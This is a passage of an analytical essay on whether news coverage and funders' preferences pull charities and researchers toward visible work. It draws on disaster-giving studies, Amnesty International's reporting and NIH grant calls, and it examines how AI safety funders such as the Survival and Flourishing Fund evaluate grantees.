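News coverage has larger measured effects on giving than evidence does, at least after a disaster. For *Media Coverage & Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* (2006), a working paper later published in a journal, Brown and Minty asked about three dozen US charities for their daily online donations after the Indian Ocean tsunami, and eight agreed. Over the 100 days after the tsunami, each extra minute of coverage on the three main evening news programmes was associated with a 13.2% increase in an average agency's donations that day, or roughly $9,600. An extra 700-word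 story in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal was associated with an 18.2% increase.

Generous giving can itself become news, and charities may advertise on the same days that the news covers a disaster, so Brown and Minty looked for changes in tsunami coverage that had nothing to do with donors. Television had less time for the tsunami when there was more news from the Iraq war. Using only the changes in coverage predicted by war news, they got nearly the same estimate, between 13.2% and 13.9%. This is good evidence that coverage caused at least some of the giving. The method would fail if war news affected giving in some other way, for instance by making people anxious about money.

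Media attention to a cause doesn't help every organisation that works on it. The effect varied widely among the eight agencies. More television coverage raised donations to five, made no detectable difference to two and may have slightly reduced donations to one. Brown and Minty suggest that some of that last agency's usual donors may have given to another agency instead.

Donations also depend on the kind of news story. In *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?*, Brown and Wong studied donations after a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008. Stories about events strongly increased donations on the day they appeared, but human-interest stories and stories about institutions had no discernible effect. An earthquake in China the same month seemed to draw donations away from Myanmar.

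Public attention may move money between causes as well as increase the total given. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Media and message* reports that by February 2005 the international community had given $550 for each person affected by the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, against $9.40 for each person affected by conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The gap is consistent with the difference in media coverage, but the two emergencies also differed in many other ways. The article also cites a Charities Aid Foundation estimate that the tsunami appeal diverted about £48 million from other British charities.

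### How much of this applies to AI safety

AI safety nonprofits get most of their money from professional grantmakers, but almost none of these studies are about professionals. The nearest evidence is a meta-analysis by Hung and colleagues, which found that institutions such as foundations react less to the price of giving than individuals do. They suggest this is because institutions better understand why charities need to spend money on administration, and because foundations have to pay out part of their assets each year anyway. Coefficient's staff are therefore unlikely to turn down a good research group because of high overhead. But a grantmaker who ignores overhead may still rely on another imperfect measure, such as publications.

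Overhead aversion is also weak evidence of whether donors favour visible research, because a group that works on theory and a group that builds demonstrations may spend the same share of their budgets on administration. A strict dislike of overhead could even discourage charities from spending on publicity. Gregory and Howard argue that charities should usually report marketing and communications as overhead, although many count all of it as programme spending.

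The experiments by Caviola and colleagues are more relevant, because AI safety donors also have to judge something that is hard to evaluate. Participants who saw one charity went by its overhead, while those who saw two chose the more effective one. A small donor who reads a single year-end appeal is more like the participants who saw one charity, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, who can compare applicants, are more like those who saw two. But the participants who compared charities knew how many lives each would save per $1,000, and no AI safety group can offer a figure like that. If a recommender compares two groups and the clearest difference is that one has more papers or a better-known benchmark, the comparison could worsen the bias towards legible work.

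Results from J-PAL's "large" donors, who had given at least $100, are also hard to generalise to Coefficient, whose average AI grant in 2025 was about 18,000 times that. And Freedom from Hunger could cite a randomised trial of its programme, whereas AI safety groups can offer good evidence only about intermediate steps towards reducing risk, such as whether a safety method works on today's models.

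Small donors to AI safety are probably better informed than the people on a hunger charity's mailing list. Some work in the field or follow its debates on LessWrong, where readers could learn about Karlan and Wood's experiment. They may welcome technical evidence that would discourage other small donors. But no one seems to have run a comparable experiment on small AI safety donors, and people who know the research on donor biases can still have those biases.

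Media attention is likely to matter most for groups that depend on small gifts. Brown and Minty measured online donations made within hours of a news report, whereas a grantmaker at Coefficient investigates a proposal before approving it. If Brown and Wong's results carry over, news of an AI accident would bring in more donations than a newspaper profile of a safety organisation. A demonstration staged by a nonprofit could have some of the same effect, because it gives reporters an event to cover. Similarly, in November 2005 the International Rescue Committee, a relief agency, put the tsunami back in the news by giving its Freedom Award to two former US presidents for their work on behalf of the victims. Brown and Minty's donation data ended seven months before the award, so they couldn't estimate whether it raised money.

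## Do organisations and scientists change their subject to suit funders and the press?

Donors' preferences can change research only if the people they fund respond to them. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from Amnesty International, the human rights organisation. In *Transnational Information Politics*, Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) compared which countries Amnesty's staff chose to write about with other people's records of where abuses were worst. The study covered 148 countries from 1986 to 2000. Large relief agencies often have contracts with government donors that specify the country where they must spend the money, but Amnesty accepts no government money, so any influence on its choices had to come from private supporters, the press or its own strategy.

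### Which countries Amnesty wrote about

Ron and colleagues counted 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases. A background report is long, relies on research inside the country and goes to specialists such as UN officials and academics. A press release is short and mainly for journalists and the general public. For each country and year, they estimated how the number of publications varied with each of these factors while the others stayed the same:

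- how severe the abuses were, based on a five-point score for torture, arbitrary detention and political killings, the country's political openness, whether it was at war, and the share of its people killed in the fighting
- how powerful the country was and how much foreign aid it received, including US military aid
- how many nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) were based there
- how many articles *The Economist* and *Newsweek* ran about its human rights abuses
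- how much Amnesty had published on the country the year before

The table turns their main results into percentages:

| Difference between two otherwise similar countries | Background reports | Press releases |
|---|---|---|
| One more point on the five-point repression score | +25% | +80% |
| One more percent of the population killed in war | +5% | +10% |
| An economy twice as large | No clear effect | +9% |
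| Twice as much US military aid | +3% (weak evidence) | No clear effect |
| One more article that year in each magazine | No clear effect | +24% |
| One more publication of the same type the year before | +10% | +15% |

Amnesty could be expected to publish about 2.4 times as many background reports, and about ten times as many press releases, on a country with the worst repression score as on an otherwise similar country with the best score. This relationship could be partly circular, because the scores came from Amnesty's own annual reports. But scores based on US State Department reports gave similar ratios of about 2.5 and 9.

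Media attention was related to Amnesty's press releases but had no clear effect on its background reports. One more article in each magazine is a big change, since the average country got fewer than one a year in the two magazines combined. So the press probably affected Amnesty's output a lot for a few prominent countries and little for most others.

Of the study's results, the one for background reports comes closest to showing no drift, but it depends on the statistical technique used. Some of the other techniques Ron and colleagues tried did find a link between media coverage and background reports, while another found no clear link even for press releases.

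How much Amnesty had written about a country the year before also mattered. In a simpler model, the other factors together explained about 39% of the variation in background reports, and adding the previous year's count raised that to 69%. These shares are rough because the technique isn't well suited to counts. One reason Amnesty's managers had for staying with a country was that its government might take a drop in reporting to mean that Amnesty no longer considered it abusive. Building expertise on a country is also expensive.

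Even so, Amnesty's output often didn't match the scale of the suffering. Of the ten countries with the deadliest wars, only Rwanda was among those Amnesty covered most. Sudan, where fighting directly killed more than 1.2 million people, was on neither of Amnesty's top-ten lists. The United States had the most press releases, with 136. The gap may be partly because researchers can't easily work inside a closed or collapsing country.

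Journalists also write stories because Amnesty has published something, so the 24% figure for press releases doesn't show that Amnesty was following the press. In monthly data for 199 countries, Ron and colleagues found that press releases predicted later coverage, and vice versa.

### Is following the news a mistake?

Amnesty's staff mostly defended the practice. Rodgers interviewed 68 people at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, the second-largest human rights group, and the team discussed the results with senior managers. A former head of Amnesty had already said publicly that the organisation responded both to severe abuses and to "windows of opportunity" to influence the agenda. Managers thought abuses by powerful countries set an example for others. One manager at Human Rights Watch said that American conduct at Guantanamo lowered standards for everyone far more than comparable conduct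 by China or Egypt would.

This is a serious argument, because officials are more likely to read about a country already in the news. For an AI safety group, the equivalent would be publishing research on a danger while legislators are debating it, rather than a year earlier, when it might achieve nothing.

Money raised through publicity can also fund less visible work. One Amnesty manager said the group raised money by reporting on high-profile countries and then spent part of it on countries that got less attention. If so, work on obscure countries may have grown even as its share of the group's work fell. But this is one manager's account, with no budget figures to support it.

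In 1993 and 1994, Amnesty began to publish more press releases and fewer background reports, after internal critics complained that long reports on little-known countries "fell flat". Its leaders asked for shorter, punchier reports. Other staff thought Amnesty had gone too far. One said its efforts in Afghanistan declined when Western journalists left. Another said nobody would put out a press release on Mauritania, because the press didn't care about the place.

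The change in format could be adaptation, but the internal critics argued that Amnesty needed to be relevant, and they may have been right about what worked. Rodgers (2009), in *When do opportunities become trade-offs for social movement organizations?*, puts more weight on outside pressure. She found that Amnesty and Human Rights Watch both adapted their structures and campaigning to the media's tastes and routines, and became more alike as a result. Eight of the ten countries that Human Rights Watch covered most in the 1990s were also on Amnesty's lists.

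That similarity weakens the case for following the news. One group may sensibly concentrate on countries in the headlines, but if every large group does so, nobody is left to work on the others. Following the news may also lower the quality of the work. *Information politics versus organizational incentives*, a study of groups like Amnesty, argues that news coverage puts pressure on them to comment even when their information is poor, although they also have a strong incentive to stay credible.

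Ron and colleagues measured how much Amnesty published, not what its publications achieved. Their results are good evidence that attention is linked to what an organisation produces, but we can't judge from them whether another report on Sudan would have done more good than another on the United States.

### Reshaping a cause to win support

Local movements also compete for the attention of groups like Amnesty. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), the political scientist Clifford Bob argues that there are far more movements than international NGOs can help, so movements reshape their causes to fit what those NGOs already care about. Ron and colleagues quote his earlier description of a market in which "legions of desperate groups vie for scarce attention, sympathy, and money".

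One of Bob's cases is the Ogoni, a minority in the oil-producing south of Nigeria. The chapter *From Ethnic to Environmental Conflict* (Bob, 2010) covers the Movement for the Survival of the Ogoni People and its leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa. In August 1990 the movement signed a bill of rights addressed to Nigeria's military government. *Remember Ken Saro-Wiwa*, an online history, describes its central demands as ethnic autonomy and self-determination. The government did nothing about them.

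Saro-Wiwa then looked for help abroad. Bob recounts that Greenpeace and Amnesty turned down his early requests, and that he began to emphasise pollution and the oil company Shell more. He took the Ogoni's complaints to the United Nations in July 1992. That December, according to E-International Relations, the movement gave Shell thirty days to agree to pay $10 billion in royalties and damages, stop all environmental damage, cover its exposed high-pressure pipelines and negotiate over future drilling. Saro-Wiwa led a march of around 300,000 people when the deadline passed on 4 January 1993, the opening day of the UN's International Year of the World's Indigenous People.

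Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch eventually supported the movement, but foreign support didn't save its leader, Saro-Wiwa. The government tried him and nine others in 1995 and executed him and eight other Ogoni men that November.

The order of events fits adaptation, because the movement changed its emphasis after Saro-Wiwa learned what foreign groups would support. But the Ogoni hadn't invented the environmental grievance. By Bob's own summary, they had protested against environmental destruction throughout the five years in which they sought autonomy. *Pipe Dreams*, an essay on Saro-Wiwa and Shell, says they asked for "a measure of environmental self-determination", which combines the two aims. The movement seems to have changed its emphasis more than its aims. The trial also made the case a natural one for Amnesty, whatever the movement said about oil, because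 Amnesty was best known for its work on political prisoners.

The Ogoni's change of emphasis resembles a nonprofit rewording its grant applications. It is risky because backers attracted by one part of the work may later fund only that part.

Bob's evidence comes from close study of particular movements, so it can't show how common this is. Ron and colleagues tested a related idea, that strong local advocates attract more international attention. In their main results, countries with more NGOs got no more coverage from Amnesty once they controlled for other factors, although several alternative techniques did find a link. The test is rough because the number of registered organisations is a poor measure of how well any one of them presents its cause.

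### Reporting to donors and learning from mistakes

A funder can also affect an organisation's work without preferring any subject, simply by requiring reports. Ebrahim (2005), in *Accountability myopia*, challenges the assumption that more accountability is always better. He describes two kinds of short-sightedness in nonprofits that provide services:

- People treat each relationship separately, as if what a charity owes its donors had nothing to do with what it owes its clients and staff. They may then overlook that a donor's paperwork takes time away from clients.
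- People treat accountability as following rules and meeting short-term targets, when it should be a way of achieving lasting social change.

Funders and the press both affect how an organisation evaluates itself. Suppose a think tank promises a donor six briefings in a year and realises after the second that officials need something else. If the donor only counts briefings, the think tank will seem to succeed by writing four more and to fail if it stops to rethink. Ebrahim (2003) found in *Accountability in practice* that NGOs put most of their effort into answering to donors and had less developed ways of answering to the people they serve, or to their own staff and mission.

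This may keep a group on the subject it first promised, rather than draw it towards visible ones, because its staff have little time or reason to find out whether they chose badly. Such a group would appear to have resisted drift.

The evidence that reporting crowds out learning is fairly thin. Christensen and Ebrahim (2006), in *How does accountability affect mission?*, studied one nonprofit that served immigrants and refugees and found that donors' requirements didn't necessarily help it achieve its mission. Staff coped by answering to one another, keeping some slack in their schedules and building evaluation into their daily work. Christensen and Ebrahim suggest that funders might gain more by paying for this kind of coordination than by asking for more detailed reports.

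Others think the conflict between accountability and learning is overstated. Irene Guijt argues that the two seem incompatible only when people take accountability to mean reporting on deliverables agreed in advance. *A study of accountability in two organizational learning frameworks* (Baxter, Colledge and Turner, 2017) found that accountability helped one system for learning in the UK's Royal Air Force and harmed another. The effect probably depends largely on what people have to account for. For example, a donor could ask a think tank what it got wrong that year and what it changed as a result.

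### The price of moving a scientist

Research on scientists tests more directly whether money changes what people work on. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own topics, but sometimes it sets aside money for a topic it chooses and invites applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much extra money it takes to move a scientist towards a new subject.

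He compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives more weight to rare terms that both contain. This produced a similarity score for more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Only about one pairing in 1,800 led to an application. Myers then estimated how much a larger pot of money raised the chance of applying, and how much a closer match did. If V is the value of applying to a scientist, p is the money on offer and s is the similarity score, the amount of redirection that extra money can buy is

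(∂V/∂p) / (∂V/∂s)

The numerator is how much the scientist gains from a little more money, and the denominator is how much the scientist loses by moving a little further from familiar work. A larger pot of money also attracts more competitors, which makes each application less likely to succeed. Myers therefore estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect and adjusted for that.

Getting a scientist to change subject by one standard deviation, a common measure of the spread in a set of scores, took about four times as much expected funding. That was an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018).

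One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The scientist's average next project, and projects one standard deviation either side of it, might be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a new way to track genetic changes in viruses, all of which are still virology. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

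If switching costs this much, a funder who wants more work on a subject will mostly get it from people already working on or near that subject. This makes adaptation less plausible, at least among established scientists, and selection more so. A funder of AI safety who wants more demonstrations may find it much cheaper to expand a team that already builds them than to persuade a theorist to start.

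Giving existing grantees more money may add to this effect. In a survey experiment with researchers, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that larger grants led them to expand current projects at the expense of new directions.

AI safety researchers would probably change topics for less money than NIH scientists would. Single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000, and many NIH applicants have spent decades on one specialism. AI safety is a young field, and much of its research needs only computers and access to models. NIH scientists who ignore a call can also apply for ordinary grants on their own topics. An AI safety group that relies on one funder may have no such alternative, and resource dependence theory predicts that a funder's influence is strongest in that situation.

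Myers also measured changes in topic, not format. A researcher who turns a technical experiment into a demonstration for journalists might barely change topic by his measure, but the demonstration could still take months that would otherwise have gone into research.

Redirected money does not always favour popular subjects. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in what they funded. A director of the National Institute of Mental Health gave similar reasons, including opening up neglected fields and supporting risky science that might do badly in ordinary peer review. Members of Congress also influence funding by asking for research on particular diseases, often after patient groups lobby them. But Myers cites evidence that this lobbying is heavier for diseases that do more harm and offer better scientific opportunities, so in this case public pressure partly follows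 need.

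## How do AI safety funders judge work they cannot measure?

What grantmakers look at partly determines whether AI safety groups drift towards visible work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's decision-making is the easiest to study, because the fund publishes its procedure and several of its recommenders have written about taking part. It is much smaller than Coefficient and chooses grants in an unusual way, so other funders may behave differently.

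### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Jaan Tallinn created the fund largely so that other people would decide where his donations went. Tallinn wanted to be able to tell people this so that he wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was trying to raise money. Mowshowitz, a blogger who also runs Balsa Research, was a recommender for the fund in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

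The main round has five steps:

1. An applicant normally needs an early "speculation grant" to be considered. People whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen approve these grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.
2. Recommenders look through the applications and draw a value curve for each one they might support. The curve depends on how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could use in total, and how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls in between.
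3. Recommenders meet to discuss the applicants they disagree about, and revise their curves. Anyone with a conflict of interest can answer questions about an applicant but can't fund it.
4. Software gives each recommender an imaginary budget and then lets them take turns, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explained after a 2023 round. On each turn, a little money goes wherever that recommender's curves show it would do the most good. In 2021 each turn was worth $1,000.
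5. The funders decide how much money to put behind each recommender. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic recommender more than it needs general approval. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. About 97% of that came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, a panel that looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power. The six recommenders on the main track accounted for only $46,000.

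The last step can also greatly change the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom Track's recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million that year, but they directed about $14 million, almost as much as the main track.

This system should help research that few people can judge, because one specialist who understands a project can get it funded even if the others are indifferent. In 2025, the fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, who had complained the year before that money in AI alignment goes to easy problems with tangible results. One grant doesn't refute his complaint, but it shows that a researcher can get money from this fund while working on problems he thinks most funders neglect.

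The fund also averages everyone's curves to create an artificial extra recommender, which gives some weight to broad but moderate support. In 2025 this average accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research nonprofit. Objections count for less. In 2021, when Mowshowitz first took part, a recommender who thought a project was harmful could do little except try to persuade its supporters.

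The curves also favour applicants who ask for a lot. Suppose a recommender has $600,000 to divide between two groups, and the first dollar would do equal good at either. The value of an extra dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000 for the small group and $1 million for the large one. The software divides the money so that the next dollar would be equally valuable at both, which gives the small group $100,000 and the large one $500,000. If the small group had convinced the recommender that it could use up to $400,000, it would have received about $171,000.

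A recommender can adjust the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought that he and his colleagues hadn't corrected nearly enough. He worried that organisations would learn to grow larger than they needed to be, because a record of raising and spending money helps them raise more.

### What impressed recommenders in 2021

Mowshowitz was one of six recommenders who distributed $9.6 million in 2021. Afterwards he listed ten things that would get an organisation more money from the fund, and stressed that they weren't what he wanted organisations to do. Three are to apply, ask for a lot, and have a credible plan for spending it. Another three are about not alarming anyone: avoiding obvious potential harms, avoiding unpleasant associations, and not being caught lying.

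The other four concern what recommenders can easily recognise. An applicant should clearly explain how its work will have an impact, in terms that fit a cause funders already accept. It should also show that it is competent, seem committed to that cause, and know insiders, but not so closely that they have to recuse themselves. A plan to write a series of AI policy papers, for example, easily passed as useful because people in the field already saw such papers as a way to have an impact.

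A group with several small, concrete achievements looked able to deliver, while one that had tried a few very ambitious projects without results looked as if something was wrong with it. Yet the projects most worth trying may be ones that will probably fail. Mowshowitz compared this to academic funding and thought that people eventually notice and adapt their plans.

None of the ten items is about press coverage. A well-organised series of technical reports could satisfy the list as well as a famous demonstration, and a controversial public campaign might do worse than either. The list is therefore evidence that recommenders favoured legibility, but only weak evidence that they favoured visibility.

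It is also one participant's impression. Mowshowitz didn't compare successful applications with rejected ones, and he had strong disagreements with effective altruism, the movement whose name or branding was used by the groups that received most of that year's money.

In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had more money than they wanted to give out, and any one of them, deciding alone, would have returned a substantial part of the budget. Being good enough was mostly sufficient to get funded. Mowshowitz wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that good opportunities had become plentiful by the next time he took part. In 2025 many strong applicants were outgrowing what the recommenders could support. Presentation probably matters more now, because a slightly clearer story can put one good group ahead of another.

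Mowshowitz has also become more worried about the effects on researchers. In 2025 he argued that people become less productive when they must regularly justify their existence and keep thinking about how others will judge their work. He considers this a constant distraction at best and, by default, "a severe warping effect". By contrast, anonymous donors support his own writing with almost no conditions, and he feels no pressure to make it legible for them. He doesn't describe a particular researcher who changed topic, so his argument is an informed opinion about how researchers adapt, not a documented case.

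### Two hundred proposals in the 2026 round

*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), written by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes a process with far too little time for careful judgement. The recommender recounts being told to spend one hour glancing at the top of 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4 for how much it deserved a closer look. With 200 applications, that is 18 seconds each. The recommender probably didn't read any application in full, and recommenders often relied on AI-written summaries.

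The longer investigations had problems too. Most recommenders were new to the job and had little training. They also lacked much of what professional grantmakers know about particular organisations, and nobody was responsible for following applicants from year to year. Some value curves didn't match what the recommenders believed. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until a colleague objected. Someone who may have been that recommender replied that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

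The head of the company that runs the fund published a reply with several corrections. There were about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. Recommenders had to skim all of them but needed to form opinions on only 50, and they used the fund's software to divide up the closer investigations. Staff had written the confusing short names that the recommender blamed on AI. The company head also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications and leave less attention for the serious ones, but didn't dispute the one-hour skim or the use of AI summaries.

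The recommender still thought the fund's grants were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Their criticism was mostly about poor information, and they did not claim in the post that famous groups had an advantage. But someone who has 18 seconds to decide whether to look closer will probably rely on what they already know about an organisation, which they could have learned through publicity. Mowshowitz spent well over the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still found "substantial reliance on heuristics" inevitable.

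That year's recommenders also had to apply new rules meant to limit the share of money for advocacy projects, so a well-known campaign could be at a disadvantage even if they thought highly of it.

### After the money has gone out

Funders who can't predict which work will succeed could still check afterwards whether it did. In August 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors argued that most donors in effective altruism don't do this, and that better monitoring would help most in AI governance, meaning work on laws and policies for AI. The Berlin think tank Future Matters had found that 13 of 22 major donors, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything.

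One of the adviser's examples is a grantee that reported its 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, the grantee said that only 20% had been even partly implemented, which would be four. The adviser doesn't identify the grantee or its field, so the example can't count as evidence about AI governance specifically. Four out of 20 may be a good result for a policy group. The adviser objects that the grantee didn't report this figure at first and that the donor didn't require it to.

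Even a real sign of influence can mislead. The adviser recalls an organisation reporting that someone it had placed in government had written a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended.

The adviser's solution is to agree on a few targets before sending the money, ask the grantee how likely it is to meet each one, and score them all once a year. A climate advocacy group made such a plan in 2025, giving itself a 60% chance of protecting a tax credit for geothermal and nuclear power and a 25% chance of protecting certain government loans and energy funding.

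The probabilities matter because a group with many unlikely targets will usually meet at least one, and it could report only that one to its donors. If it has ten independent targets with a 20% chance each, the chance of meeting at least one is 89%. A donor with the full list would expect about two successes. Meeting all ten would suggest that the targets were too easy.

Judging groups by targets they set in advance would reduce the advantage of those that are good at describing their activities. A policy group could get credit for language in a bill that nobody outside the legislature knew it had written. It could tell its funder privately, since claiming credit in public can damage its relations with officials. But targets can distort work. A theorist may not know in January which question will seem worth asking in June, and a donor who treats a refusal to set targets as a warning sign,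 as one adviser recommends, might turn away such researchers.

The adviser's firm employs a specialist in this kind of monitoring, so it has something to gain from demand for it. The adviser thinks a plan should take a grantee about half a day, but someone who had done this work inside a nonprofit replied that it takes longer for even one funder, and much longer when several want different targets. Weak checking is not unique to AI safety. GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its rigour, only began to review its past grants systematically in 2025, and found that some had done much better than it had predicted and others worse.

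Some grantees don't know what their donors are looking for. The director who built up the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, complained of never learning how many bills donors expected the group to influence for $2 million, how many officials to meet or how much press coverage to get. The director had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored every application against written criteria. For instance, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

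The director found that the five largest institutional funders of AI safety mostly judged governance applications informally, without criteria like these. All five received a draft, and none sent a correction that changed this conclusion.

Without written criteria, groups have to guess what funders value, and press coverage is an obvious guess. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason for caution about adopting such criteria, since awarding points for coverage would give applicants a precise reason to chase it. A grantmaker's overall judgement is harder to game, though a friendly relationship or a good talk can sway it without anyone noticing.

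### When attention is what the funder is buying

A funder may infer that a well-known research group does good research. Some funders also pay for attention directly. A donor who supports a video about AI risk wants people to watch it, so its audience is part of the result. The donor may still doubt whether viewers do anything useful with what they learn, and whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere.

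Journalism is one example. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, including grants to newsrooms (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for Tarbell in 2025. About half came from the artificial average recommender, which suggests that several people supported the grant. Such funding draws attention to AI, but not necessarily to AI safety nonprofits, and reporters may criticise their work.

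Video has produced the field's most detailed attempt to put a price on attention. In 2025, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated what donors get for their money from channels that cover AI safety. Chen works at Manifund, which had funded several such channels and wanted better estimates of their impact. Abramovitch, who recommends grants for Manifund, chose this formula:

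quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, where an average person counts as 1 and the president of the United States might count as a billion. Qf is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of video by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. Qm is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. Dividing the total quality-adjusted minutes by the cost, including the value of unpaid work, gives quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

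Suppose a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it. That is about 33 minutes of viewing per dollar. Multiplying by an audience weight of 4, a fidelity weight of 0.5 and an agreement weight of 0.75 gives about 50 adjusted minutes per dollar. An audience weight of 12 would triple that to about 150. The real estimate gave the animation channel Rational Animations an audience weight of 4 and Miles a weight of 12.

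Chen and Abramovitch concluded that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement and about 10 for paying people the world's average income to watch.

The creator of one channel, The Inside View, raised serious objections to the data. The estimate gave the creator's TikTok account about 18 unadjusted minutes per dollar. The creator calculated 389, counting only the weeks that a grant had paid for. Abramovitch insisted on including unpaid work, which reduced the figure to about 160. They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch gave the account a combined weight of about 0.1, while the creator gave it about 1. The change from 18 to 160 minutes and the difference in weights together alter the adjusted result by a factor of roughly ninety. The creator had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the change in minutes alone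 raised the estimate almost ninefold.

The audience weights also depend on whom Abramovitch asked. He asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and gave Miles a high weight because everyone mentioned him and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Most of the 50 were at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or a local social event. This is a reasonable way to find channels that recruit people into the field, but it would miss a channel that mainly persuades voters elsewhere in the country.

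Another objection is to counting minutes at all, since the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters less than the first. Abramovitch answered that people rarely act because of a one-minute clip, but may change careers after a long interview or a book. His answer could hold for the first hour but not the tenth, and the formula counts both hours equally.

Viewing time may also be a poor predictor of what viewers do next. A video by a small channel called Siliconversations, which urged people to email their elected representatives about AI, led to more than 2,000 emails when it had about 80,000 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI, the campaign group whose email tool both videos promoted, had 1.4 million views but reportedly produced far fewer emails. Ranking the two by viewing time could therefore put the video that produced fewer emails first. But emails are also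 only an output, and nobody measured whether they changed a vote.

The metric can rank a popular channel below less popular ones. Rational Animations had the most views in the comparison but ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness, because it had spent about $4.4 million. A donor who trusted the ranking would have been less impressed by the channel than one who looked only at its audience.

Critics of visibility worry more about which work gets measured. Abramovitch started with communications because they were "easiest to get metrics" for, and he warned that his estimate shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. But a funder can now compare a video with a Super Bowl advertisement, and has no similar comparison for a theoretical research programme. Chen had suggested running a fellowship for video creators at Mox. Mox then advertised one for twenty people, citing the estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes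 per dollar and calling the fellowship an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". Whether it would take money from research depends on who pays for it and what they would otherwise have funded.

### Private knowledge and the advantage of insiders

Many funders know the people they fund, so they can judge work by more than the publicity it gets. Coefficient's specialists, for example, can learn from private conversations that a little-known project is going well or that a celebrated one isn't. A researcher can also show them a failed experiment and explain why it was worth running, which would be unlikely to win over donors in a fundraising letter.

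Mowshowitz advises individual donors to use their private knowledge in the same way. He argues that the best opportunities anyone can recognise have probably been funded already, so a donor who looks only for easily recognised opportunities will tend to find ones that others had reason to pass over. A donor who knows why others missed a project, for example because they have never heard of it, has a better chance of finding something valuable. On this view, donors should be keener to fund work that is hard for strangers to understand, as long as the donors understand it themselves.

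But private knowledge helps people whom funders already know. In 2021 Mowshowitz saw three reasons insiders did better: they were more likely to hear about the fund and know how to apply, recommenders could ask trusted friends about them, and familiar affiliations made people comfortable. Connections could also reduce an applicant's funding. Mowshowitz had to withdraw from decisions about Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and believes Lightcone received less as a result.

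Grantmakers often have similar backgrounds. The former director of the Center for AI Policy looked up the careers of AI safety staff at the five largest institutional funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. Public profiles can omit jobs, and experience funding other charities might not help someone judge AI research. But people with similar careers may recognise the same signs of quality and overlook the same applicants.

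Someone who directed grants at Google's charitable arm for ten years suggests a similar problem, that funders in a hurry choose organisations they can check quickly, which tend to be close to their own network. The former grantmaker recalls a $2 million grant to a Black-led group that worked to reduce gun violence. Google's rules didn't require a senior vice president to approve a grant of that size, but one was asked to approve it anyway. The former grantmaker presents the wider pattern as a hypothesis and has asked for evidence against it.

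Researchers who don't know grantmakers personally may face more pressure to be visible. A researcher who has worked with a grantmaker for years can explain an obscure project in conversation, but one in a country with no AI safety organisations may need a widely read paper or a demonstration just to get a meeting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders each round, which can help such outsiders because a group unknown to one panel may find a supporter on the next. However, a group with little public profile that has earned one panel's trust may have to explain its work from the beginning to another.

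## Did organisations with money in the bank also turn to publicity?

Two AI safety groups took up public campaigning even though they could manage for years without new donations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades on technical research before it set out to warn the public about AI. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, received a gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 and has since turned to campaigning. If organisations seek publicity to please donors, these two should have been among the least tempted, so a change of belief would explain their campaigning more easily than fundraising would. But MIRI first moved away from publicity, for reasons that complicate that explanation.

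### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

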